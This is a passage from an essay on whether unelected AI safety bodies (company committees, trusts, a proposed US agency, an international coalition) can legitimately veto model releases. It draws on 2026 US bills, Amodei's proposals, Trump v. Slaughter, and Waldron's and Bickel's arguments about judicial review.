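| NSA, under the June 2026 order | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president | It cannot halt a model | Not applicable |

### Bills before Congress

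Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. According to Mills, the act would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year would cost up to about $91 million. A company with financial commitments as large as Anthropic's could treat that as a modest business expense unless the board counted many violations at once.

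Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would instead set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers could not deploy an advanced system unless they took part, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A bad test result would not by itself stop a company that took part from deploying its system.

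Both bills will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both houses, and their leaders have promised AI legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes two academics who disagree about its chances. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, and doubts enough Republicans would vote to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate.

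### Amodei's proposals of June and November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put forward the most prominent plan for a US agency that could block AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that lawmakers should regulate advanced AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He had previously favored only requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and incidents. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

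Under the June proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and to protect companies from political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

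The comparison with aircraft helps explain the procedure, but it makes the task look easier than it is. Aviation regulators have learned from decades of accidents and know fairly well what makes an aircraft crash. Nobody has comparable experience with loss of control over an AI system, so a tester's verdict would depend much more on judgment. The essay also does not specify who would appoint the agency's head or who could reverse a block, which are both very important if the verdict depends on judgment.

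In November Amodei went further. Amodei now proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test every frontier model.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
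- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

In June the power to block covered only the release of a model, but in November it also covered training and internal use. The wider power would close the gap in the EU's rules, because an agency could step in before a company had sold anything. Amodei added that these decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process". In the United States, such a process would normally let a company challenge a block in court.

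The speed limit might be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. With that discretion, it would help set the pace of an industry, which is a broader choice than whether one model is safe. The fifth principle suggests the same.

### Criticism from both directions

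Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics object to government review of AI models in general. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, made this objection a few days before Amodei's June essay, in response to the executive order and to an Anthropic post that favored having the option of a pause.

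The group warned against letting a national security agency review information technology before its release, even under a voluntary scheme. It argued that governments have used security claims to gain power over individuals, citing the decades in which the United States treated encryption as a weapon and tried to keep strong versions from civilians. A mandatory power to block models would make this worry stronger. The argument is a good reason to limit what the agency may consider and to require it to explain its decisions. It is a weaker reason to have no agency, because a few companies would then make the same decisions.

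Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supported the first three principles. But he estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and systems able to do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with a wide range of outcomes. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, and he wants an early pause followed by negotiations with China.

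Lifland also doubted that any administrative process could avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He still wanted the government to have the power to block models, because he trusted companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. If he is right, the agency would sometimes stop a model that competent people considered safe. Good procedure can make officials explain such a decision, but the decision would still rest partly on judgment.

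Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But he considered Anthropic's own safety standards, which it wants competitors to match, "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's influence over the question itself. Responding to the September essay in which Amodei first called for a slower pace, he pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race. A company in the lead may well benefit from rules that slow everyone down, which is a reason for someone else to write them even if the rules are good.

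### Whether a US agency could be independent of the president

For most of the last century, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from political pressure by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, but overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The Court held that Congress could not restrict his power to dismiss her.

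The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the president, so officials who use part of that power must answer to the president. The majority thought they would do so only if the president could dismiss them at will. Chief Justice John Roberts defended this on democratic grounds, saying that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). The three dissenters replied that no clause of the Constitution mentions the removal of such officials, and that the historical record is much less clear than the majority claimed.

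The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but its logic would almost certainly cover an agency that could halt AI models. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, as it would by ordering a company to stop a release. A president could therefore dismiss officials who blocked a favored company's model, or who refused to block a rival's. Amodei's safeguards against favoritism would have to work without the traditional safeguard of making decision-makers hard to fire.

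On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the decision more narrowly, as a ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have no long tradition to support a claim to the same exception.

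Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence over an agency. It can require the Senate to confirm the members, set a minimum number who must take part, or demand more than a simple majority for a decision. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may make an agency slow or unable to act. For an AI agency, the effect would depend on whether companies need its approval before releasing a model or may release one unless it objects. If four of five members must agree on a decision and only three do, the company cannot release the model under the first rule but can under the second.

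The Court also said that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Congress could probably set up a protected expert body that tested models and reported to Congress, as long as the body could not give orders to companies. Such a body would resemble the EU's scientific panel more than the Commission.

*Slaughter* does not apply to private bodies, so a president can dismiss the head of an agency that regulates Anthropic but not one of Anthropic's trustees. The ruling has therefore made it easier in the United States to protect a private safety body from the president than a federal one, but it has not made private bodies any more independent of the companies they oversee.

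### An international limit on training

A national agency can't stop training in another country. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. One of the plans he suggests comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition of countries led by the United States and China.

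The coalition's main rule would forbid any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, whatever the resulting model might do. Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners used them. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Because the limit is a number, officials would not have to judge each model, but they would have to lower the limit as training methods became more efficient, and decide which research counts as dangerous. These officials would ultimately answer to the member governments. Voters could not remove them directly, and a company that disagreed with the limit would have to persuade its own government to seek a change.

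The Internet Governance Project doubts that an international pause could work, because each country would have a strong incentive to cheat and nobody could force a powerful state to comply. The paper acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Under the plan, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have used its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. A coalition on AI would also have to decide whether members could veto rulings against themselves. If the United States and China could, the coalition could not stop the two countries most able to train a dangerous system. If neither could, each would have to let foreign officials overrule its own leaders on a matter it considers vital to its security.

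## The objection that unelected vetoes override the majority

The most obvious objection to unelected AI safety bodies is that they can override the majority. Critics of judicial review raise the same objection against judges, and Alexander Bickel and Jeremy Waldron wrote its best-known versions.

### Bickel's counter-majoritarian difficulty

In 1916 Congress passed a law against child labor, and two years later the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four. Hamilton would have said that such judges enforce the people's own instructions. In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), Bickel objected that they override the representatives of "the actual people of the here and now". Voters could remove the members of Congress who had passed the law, but not the five justices who struck it down.

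Defenders of courts often answer that Congress does not represent the public very faithfully. Bickel granted this but thought the basic problem remained, and he called judicial review "a deviant institution in the American democracy". He did not want to abolish it, because he thought courts could uphold lasting principles that legislators neglect under everyday pressure, as long as judges used the power sparingly. John Hart Ely later defended judicial review differently, arguing that courts may intervene to keep the political process open.

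### Waldron's case against judicial review

Waldron goes further and argues that judges should not have the final say on legislation in a healthy democracy. The argument assumes a society with four features:

1. Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote for its legislature.
2. Its courts also work reasonably well.
3. Most of its people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
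4. They nevertheless disagree, seriously and in good faith, about what those rights require.

If one of these assumptions fails, Waldron accepts that the argument may fail too.

People will go on disagreeing about issues such as abortion, but they still need laws on them, so they need a procedure for deciding what those laws should be. Waldron distinguishes two kinds of reasons for choosing one procedure over another. Outcome-related reasons concern how likely the procedure is to reach the right answer. Process-related reasons concern who is entitled to take part, however well they decide. For example, a parent on a bus has the right to decide whether to discipline her child, even if another passenger would make a better decision.

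Waldron finds the outcome-related reasons inconclusive. Judges spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of the constitution, and often say little about the moral question itself. When British legislators debated an abortion bill in 1966, they discussed the moral question directly and at length, and opponents of the bill praised the debate.

Waldron thinks the process-related reasons almost all favor legislatures. He imagines a citizen on the losing side of a decision who asks, "Why them? Why not me?" Legislators can answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them, and that they then decided by majority, which gave each view equal weight. Judges can point only to their indirect link to the voters, which Waldron considers a far weaker reply. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, but legislators' votes count equally because they represent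 citizens who are equals, and judges do not represent anyone.

Critics have attacked Waldron's argument from two sides. *In Defense of Judicial Review* objects that an unfair procedure may still be worth having if its results are enough better, so Waldron needs to show that they are not. Richard Fallon similarly replies that courts can prevent an especially bad kind of mistake. The legal theorist Hutchinson (2009) thinks Waldron concedes too much to courts. He doubts anyone has a reliable way to identify the correct answer to a dispute about rights, and concludes that arguments about outcomes ultimately rest on arguments about process.

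### The same argument about AI

An argument against AI safety bodies can follow the same steps, although Waldron wrote only about legislation:

1. People reasonably disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and how much danger is acceptable.
2. A procedure that gives each person an equal say should settle disagreements of this kind.
3. A safety body gives almost everyone no say.
4. A safety body's veto is therefore illegitimate.

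People do disagree about AI safety. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25 per cent were not. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and tests can narrow that part. Hutchinson's doubt therefore has less force here than it does for rights. But people also disagree about values. Two people may agree that a model has one chance in a thousand of causing a catastrophe, and still disagree about whether the cures it might find are worth that risk. No test can settle that, so the case for an equal say is strongest on questions of value.

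It is harder to say who should have an equal say. Only American citizens can vote in elections to Congress, but a catastrophe could kill people in every country. Waldron asks only that the procedure be reasonably fair, and no world legislature exists that could do better. Still, Congress can give a good answer to an American who asks "Why not me?" but hardly any answer to a Nigerian who asks the same question. An international agreement would give the Nigerian a somewhat better answer, but only because her government would have a say in it.

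The claim that safety bodies give people no say is true of Anthropic's trustees. OpenAI's committee has a weak link to voters through two state attorneys general, and the European Commission has a stronger one through the European Parliament. Waldron would probably find both links inadequate, as he does for judges. But he compares judges with legislators, because he thinks legitimacy is partly comparative. A procedure is easier to defend if it is fairer than the available alternatives, and the alternative to a safety body is often a decision by the company's chief executive.

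### When no legislature has voted

Bickel's counter-majoritarian difficulty, in its original form, would not arise if OpenAI's committee halted a new model. Congress has passed no law about whether the model should be released, so the committee would overrule only the company's managers. The halt might disappoint millions of people who wanted to use the model, and they would have a complaint, but the committee would not have overturned a decision made by their representatives.

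A critic might reply that an elected government's decision not to regulate is also a decision. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. His executive order of June 2026 also kept the testing of new models voluntary. But a policy of not regulating companies leaves them free to create committees that can stop their own releases, and Trump's September accord with AI companies relies on such private oversight.

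Congress's inaction is also poor evidence of what most people want. Waldron rejects a similar argument from defenders of courts, who say the public accepts any ruling it does not amend the constitution to reverse. An amendment usually needs much more than a majority, so the lack of one shows little. An AI law would not need an amendment, but it would have to pass both houses and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so it could fail even if most voters supported it.

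If Congress cannot act on AI, Waldron's first assumption is in doubt, and so is his conclusion. But he warns that a failing legislature does not by itself justify giving its decisions to someone else. The legislature may be repairable, and the substitute may do no better. The substitute could also delay the repair, because legislators who expect judges to correct their mistakes may take less care. Waldron does not know how often this happens. Something similar could happen with AI if members of Congress decided that the companies' own committees had made a law unnecessary.

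### Releasing a model is also a decision for everyone

A person who thinks a new model is too dangerous can refuse to use it, but that does not protect her if the model helps a stranger start a pandemic. The company's executives have decided that she will bear this risk, and she had no vote in choosing them. If she asks why they should decide instead of her, they have no better answer than a safety body has for a patient who wanted the model released.

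The objection applies to permitting a release as well as refusing one. It is a reason for a legislature to make both decisions. Until one does, abolishing a safety body only returns the decision to company executives. When the body has a veto, a release needs the agreement of two unelected groups, the executives and the safety body, so neither can expose the public to the danger on its own. Either group can still deprive the public of the benefits, as the executives could before.

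One objection is that executives differ from safety bodies because a company that releases a product is using its freedom, and free people don't need a vote before they act. This is a good argument for most products. A safety body that stopped a harmless translation program could not defend itself by saying that the release would have been undemocratic too. But freedom to act does not normally include freedom to impose a serious risk of death on people who have not agreed to it. The comparison between refusing a release and permitting one therefore holds only for models that might cause a catastrophe. People will disagree about which models those are, and a safety body that decides this for itself could use the comparison to defend almost any halt.

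### Whether a veto differs because it keeps things as they are

A veto leaves the world as it was, which may make it easier to justify than a release that can't be reversed. If a committee stops a model in March, a legislature can allow it in June, but no legislature can undo a release that has killed most of humanity. A temporary halt keeps the choice open for a later majority, which is a democratic reason for a veto even if the committee is no wiser than the public.

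Preserving the status quo can also do harm, however. When the Supreme Court struck down a federal child labor law in 1918, children went on working in mills and mines. Waldron criticizes people who think that courts can do no worse than fail to protect a right. A court can also violate rights by striking down a law that protects them. Similarly, a safety body that blocks a model able to find new medicines may leave patients to die of diseases the model could have helped cure, though these patients are harder to identify than the victims of an accident.

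Waldron values majority voting partly because it is neutral between the options. A veto favors the status quo, because it can prevent a change but cannot bring one about. Each additional body with a veto strengthens this bias. If a model needed approval from a company committee, a national agency and an international authority, any one of them could block it even if the other two approved.

A halt at one company also does not keep the world as it was, because its competitors can continue and one of them may release a similar model a few months later. The argument from reversibility is therefore strongest for a halt that covers all the leading developers and has an end date. A private committee can set an end date but cannot bind other companies. A permanent ban by such a committee would need a different defense, because it takes the choice away from later majorities.

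### What the American public wants

Polls suggest many halts would have majority support. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a national survey of 2,140 American adults in late September. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of adults wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a stricter bill, which would pause AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable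 than people).

Waldron suspects that people turn to courts when they want their opinions to count for more than they would in an election. That suspicion doesn't apply to a safety body that slows AI down when most of the public wants the same thing. But the polls do not show that a majority would support any particular halt. Someone who wants AI to slow down in general may still want a specific medical model released. Support might also fall if the questions mentioned a drawback, such as China gaining a lead. About half of adults in the September survey wanted the government to give high priority to technological innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

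The public also does not agree on who should decide. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Politicians did not do much better in Labow's figures:

| View of politicians on AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Trust the Democratic Party more | 23% |
| Trust the Republican Party more | 21% |
| Trust neither party to do a good job | 39% |
| Approve of how President Trump is dealing with AI | 31% |

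*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a survey of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. The poll came from an organization launched by Alex Bores, a politician whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed, so the result deserves some caution. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, which may help explain why Congress has not acted on such a widespread opinion.

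The demand for independent standards suggests that people could come to see a body separate from both the companies and the parties as legitimate, but it does not show that they would accept trustees who appoint one another. Agreement with the majority also cannot give a safety body the right to decide. If it could, the body would lose that right whenever opinion changed, and a polling company would have as good a claim to the veto as the trustees. The polls are evidence only against the narrower charge that a halt must override what most people want, and they cover only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the people a catastrophe would affect.

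### How often courts defeat a lasting majority

In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked how often the Supreme Court had defeated national majorities. Opinion polls covered only a short part of the Court's history, so Dahl substituted a "lawmaking majority", made up of the House and Senate majorities that had passed a law and the president who had signed it.

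Over 167 years the Supreme Court had struck down 86 provisions of federal law in 78 cases. About half of those decisions came more than four years after the law had passed, when the majority behind it might no longer have existed. Dahl therefore concentrated on the 38 cases decided within four years. Fifteen concerned minor matters, and 23 concerned policies important to the lawmaking majority. In 17 of those 23, Congress and the president eventually got the policy they wanted. The other six were mostly unclear cases or ones in which the majority was breaking up or had lost interest.

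Dahl concluded that lawmaking majorities had generally prevailed over the Supreme Court, mainly because of appointments. A new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to choose about two in a term. Presidents seldom choose opponents of their policies, and the Senate seldom confirms opponents of its majority, so after a few years the Court tends to agree with the governing coalition. He therefore thought much of the argument about whether the Court was undemocratic was irrelevant.

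But majorities sometimes had to wait a long time. After the Supreme Court struck down the first federal child labor law in 1918, Congress tried to discourage child labor through a tax, which the Court struck down in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. Congress passed another law in 1938, and the Court upheld it in 1941, 25 years after Congress passed the first law.

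In *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making*, Casper (1976) described Dahl's article as perhaps the most influential recent account of the Court's role. But Dahl's article covers only federal laws and ends in 1957, and some political scientists no longer think it fits the modern Court. In *The Will of the People* (2009), the legal scholar Barry Friedman made a related argument that relies less on appointments. Friedman argued that public opinion itself keeps the Court within limits. Politicians with enough public support can threaten to add justices, take cases away from the Court or ignore its rulings, so the justices have reason not to stray too far from public opinion for too long.

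Neither explanation is very reassuring about private safety bodies. Voters gradually change the Supreme Court by choosing the president, but they have no similar way to change Anthropic's trustees. Pressure on a private body comes mainly from inside the industry, as when employees and investors forced OpenAI to take Sam Altman back. A private body may therefore yield to the people who finance and run the company, while a majority of voters waits years for it to change.

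Dahl's explanation fits public agencies better. A new European Parliament approves a new Commission every five years. A US agency would probably come to agree with the president even faster than the Court does, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could dismiss its leaders at once. This makes the agency less likely to defeat a lasting majority, but it also means the agency may side with a president who defies one, as Trump would if he blocked every attempt to slow AI down while most Americans wanted it slower.

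### When a legislature does act

The objection is stronger when elected representatives have already decided the question. Suppose Congress debates the risks and passes a law that allows companies to release any model that meets a certain safety standard. A model meets it, but the head of an agency blocks the release anyway because she thinks Congress was too lenient. She has replaced the majority's judgment with her own. The company's executives are also unelected, but that doesn't justify her veto, because the law allows them to release the model.

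The objection is much weaker against an agency that stops a model for failing the standard, since the agency is carrying out the majority's decision. Waldron directs his argument at courts that overrule legislatures, and accepts that officials have to act within the law. He also accepts that majority voting suits some questions better than others. Passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on whom to throw overboard, but they could fairly vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. Similarly, Congress could vote on how much risk is acceptable and leave an agency to test each model. The objection applies again if the standard is so vague that the agency has to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

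A law that permits a release weighs less against a private body's veto, because the law doesn't require the release. A company's committee may decline to release a lawful model, just as a publisher may decline to print a lawful book. The objection would be stronger if the few leading companies all had committees that applied a much stricter standard than the law, because the public might then be unable to get systems that its representatives had deliberately decided to allow. Congress could respond by limiting the committees' powers, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how easily it could do so.

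Waldron is more favorable to weak-form review, which leaves the legislature with the last word. Legislators can overlook a problem in a bill, and he sees value in having someone whose job is to point it out. In New Zealand, for example, the attorney-general must tell parliament if a bill appears to violate the country's bill of rights. The EU's scientific panel similarly alerts the AI Office to dangerous models. A warning may come too late to prevent an irreversible release, but a safety body could halt the model for a limited time while elected representatives decided what to do. The majority would keep the final say if its representatives could act before the halt expired. Congress often takes years to pass a law, so a two-month halt might expire before it voted. A halt that lasted until Congress acted could become permanent without anyone having voted for it.

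## Delegation and self-binding as sources of authority

One reply to the majoritarian objection is that the people a veto binds may have set it up themselves. Anthropic's founders created the trust that can replace most of the company's directors, and Congress would create any new federal agency. If people are free to bind themselves, a body that holds them to their earlier decision may not need any further mandate.

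### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story a standard example of precommitment, acting now to prevent oneself from doing something later. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains why the ropes are compatible with Ulysses's freedom. Ulysses thinks clearly when he gives the order and knows that he won't when he hears the song. The crew have exact instructions, so they only carry out his decision.

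Some defenders of judicial review think a constitution works the same way. A democratic people knows that it may panic in a war and want to jail an unpopular minority, so while it is calm, it writes basic rights into a constitution and tells judges to strike down laws that violate them.

Freeman (1990), in *Constitutional democracy and the legitimacy of judicial review*, developed this idea by asking what free and equal citizens would agree to when choosing a constitution. They would want to protect their basic rights from later majorities, including ones they might join. They could therefore reasonably agree to let courts enforce those rights, and this limit on majority rule would respect their equality because they had accepted it as equals. Freeman bases judicial review on this agreement, whereas Hamilton based it on the separation of powers and the nature of a judge's work. Freeman thinks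 judicial review is appropriate only under certain conditions, mainly where ordinary lawmaking does not reliably protect basic rights.

While an AI company is small, its founders may expect that a valuable model will one day tempt them to ignore a warning. Like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens, they can give outsiders the power to stop them.

### Waldron's objections

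Waldron answered Freeman in *Freeman's defense of Judicial Review* (1994), and has made several objections to self-binding arguments. One is that judges have far more discretion than Ulysses's crew. A constitution may protect "freedom of speech", but judges have to decide what that includes. Ulysses would have put his crew in charge if he had told them to untie him whenever they thought best.

Safety bodies have at least as much discretion as judges. Anthropic's trustees must serve humanity's long-term benefit, a goal that gives them little specific guidance. OpenAI's committee can halt a model even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds. A company could come closer to Ulysses's order to keep him tied to the mast by promising never to release a model that fails a particular test, and letting the committee check only the result. But nobody can write a test for an unforeseen danger,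 which is a good reason to give a committee discretion.

Waldron also objects that Ulysses is one man, while a political community contains people who disagree. The majority that wrote a constitution has no better claim to be the community's true self than the majority that later wants to change it. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Holmes asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people living now. Elster came to share this concern, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he accepted that people who write constitutions often aim to bind others, not themselves.

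Self-binding is also harder to justify for AI. Ulysses's judgment is better before he hears the song, but a later majority will probably know more about AI than the majority that set up a safety body. If Congress created an agency in 2027 and voters wanted to weaken it in 2031, they might have given in to commercial pressure, learned that the danger was smaller than people had feared, or both.

Waldron points out that panics pass, so delaying a decision would guard against them and leave the majority in charge. This favors temporary halts over permanent ones. The argument is less convincing when the temptation lasts, and competition between AI companies could sustain it for years.

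### Replies to Waldron

Stephen Holmes defends constitutional limits by arguing that people can't decide anything together until they have settled on a procedure, so even perfectly rational people need to protect that procedure from constant change. Waldron replies that choosing a procedure isn't precommitment, because it leaves every outcome open, whereas Ulysses ruled one out by having himself tied to the mast.

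Kis argues that Waldron's objections would also count against elected legislatures, which Waldron supports. Representatives are a tiny minority of citizens, they may disagree with most voters, and they use their own judgment instead of following instructions. If a people can govern itself through representatives, it can stay in control without giving exact instructions. Kis also thinks that a people can have a good reason to bind itself without expecting to go mad, simply because one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions.

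This is a better defense of safety bodies than the story of Ulysses, but it depends on evidence that these bodies would decide better than executives or legislators. The people who set up a body must also keep control of it some other way, such as through appointments.

In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) challenges both sides' assumption that a commitment is real only if people impose it on themselves. If Rothwell is right, a constitution may commit people who had no part in writing it. But a safety body would then need a source of authority other than the consent of those it binds.

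### Central banks and promises that are hard to keep

Economists use a similar argument to explain why elected politicians should not set interest rates. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government may have good reason to make a promise and later have good reason to break it. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and workers and employers agree on wages that assume it. The government can then create extra jobs by letting prices rise faster than expected, because real wages fall and hiring becomes cheaper. But workers can expect this, so they ask for larger raises at the start. The country ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs.

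Robert Barro and David Gordon put this into a simple model in 1983. In one version, inflation of π per cent causes society a loss of π²/2, and each point of inflation above what people expected brings a benefit of b. Once people have formed their expectations, the government does best by choosing π = b, where the harm from a little more inflation would equal the benefit. People can work this out, so they expect inflation of b, and society loses b²/2 with no benefit from surprise. The government would avoid this loss if it could bind itself to zero inflation. It can come close by handing the decision to a central bank whose officials don't have to win elections.

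An AI company has a similar problem. It can promise to withhold a dangerous model, but once the model exists and is worth billions of dollars, its managers may persuade themselves that the test results are not so bad. Outsiders can foresee this and discount the promise. Giving the decision to a committee with no share in the profits makes the promise easier to believe.

Competition creates a different problem, which no company can solve by binding only itself. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. Its signers included Amodei and several other executives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down,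 but a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to overcome his judgment. A company in this position may have clear judgment and would slow down if the others did, so it needs an authority that can bind them all. The request is some evidence that people in the industry would accept such an authority, but the signers acted as individuals and could not consent for the public.

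### Tucker's conditions for insulating an agency

A legislature can consent on the public's behalf, within limits. Tucker (2023), *Unelected Power*, a set of slides about the 2018 book of the same name, argues that unelected officials hold too much government power and that governments no longer delegate it in a principled way. The book, by Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets conditions that a legislature should meet before it insulates an agency from everyday politics. The main conditions apply to inflation and AI safety as follows.

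| Condition | Controlling inflation | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state a clear goal and monitor progress | Yes, for example 2 per cent a year | Only for narrow goals, such as passing a set test |
| The public's preferences are fairly settled | Mostly | Most people want safety, but they disagree about how much risk to accept |
| Politicians would find it hard to keep their own promises | Yes | Yes |
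| The agency's methods work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | Not yet |
| The agency need not make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses | Mostly, though interest rates affect savers and borrowers differently | Only if its task is narrow |

The first condition is the hardest for AI safety to meet. When a central bank misses its target, everyone can see it in the published figures. An AI agency that aims to prevent catastrophe might show no clear sign of failure until one happens, because ten years without a catastrophe could mean that the agency had done well, that the models had never been dangerous, or that everyone had been lucky.

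The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of the book, adds that a legislature should plan how it will monitor the agency and object publicly and explicitly if it thinks the agency is failing. If the agency's goals conflict, delegation only moves a political choice from the legislature to the agency. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker criticizes the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on these grounds, writing that its statutory objectives are "too vague and cross-cutting" to justify insulating it. An agency told to keep AI safe while preserving innovation would be open to the same criticism.

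Congress could do better by giving an agency a narrower task, such as blocking any model that gives novices more than a certain amount of help with a biological weapon in a specified test. Legislators would set that limit, and outside experts could check the agency's work. The adjustable waiting period that Amodei proposed in November is harder to justify under Tucker's conditions, which leave choices that affect the whole economy to elected politicians.

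A narrow task also has a drawback, because the agency might discover a danger that its instructions do not cover. Baltensperger (2019), in *Tucker, Paul*, calls this a "very subtle and difficult issue" for insulated agencies in general. The law should specify in advance what happens if an agency could help contain a crisis by exceeding its mandate. For AI, the law could allow a short halt while legislators decide whether to extend the agency's powers.

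The conditions allow some discretion. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, which applies them to three US agencies, argues, like Tucker, that better governance can help where a simple rule would not produce the best decisions. AI safety is probably such a case. In the United States, though, the president may now dismiss the leaders of an agency that gives orders to companies, so Congress can no longer make such an agency fully independent.

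### What founders and investors can agree to

Five Books' *Unelected Power* quotes Tucker as saying that "the people have to be let in somehow". His conditions assume that a legislature has delegated power, but no legislature delegated any to Anthropic's trust.

The trust has the consent of the company's owners. Investors who bought shares in November 2026 could read in the prospectus that the trust would elect most of the directors, so they have little reason to complain when it does. But founders and investors can pass on only the authority they have, which includes deciding who runs their company but not how much danger other people must accept.

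The owners' consent therefore justifies a halt much better than a release. If the trust's directors refuse to release a model, they mainly restrict the company, whose owners agreed to this, whereas a risky release endangers people who never agreed to the arrangement. Anthropic's founders have also bound themselves less tightly than Ulysses did, because they can change the trust with enough support from others.

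### Private power over competitors

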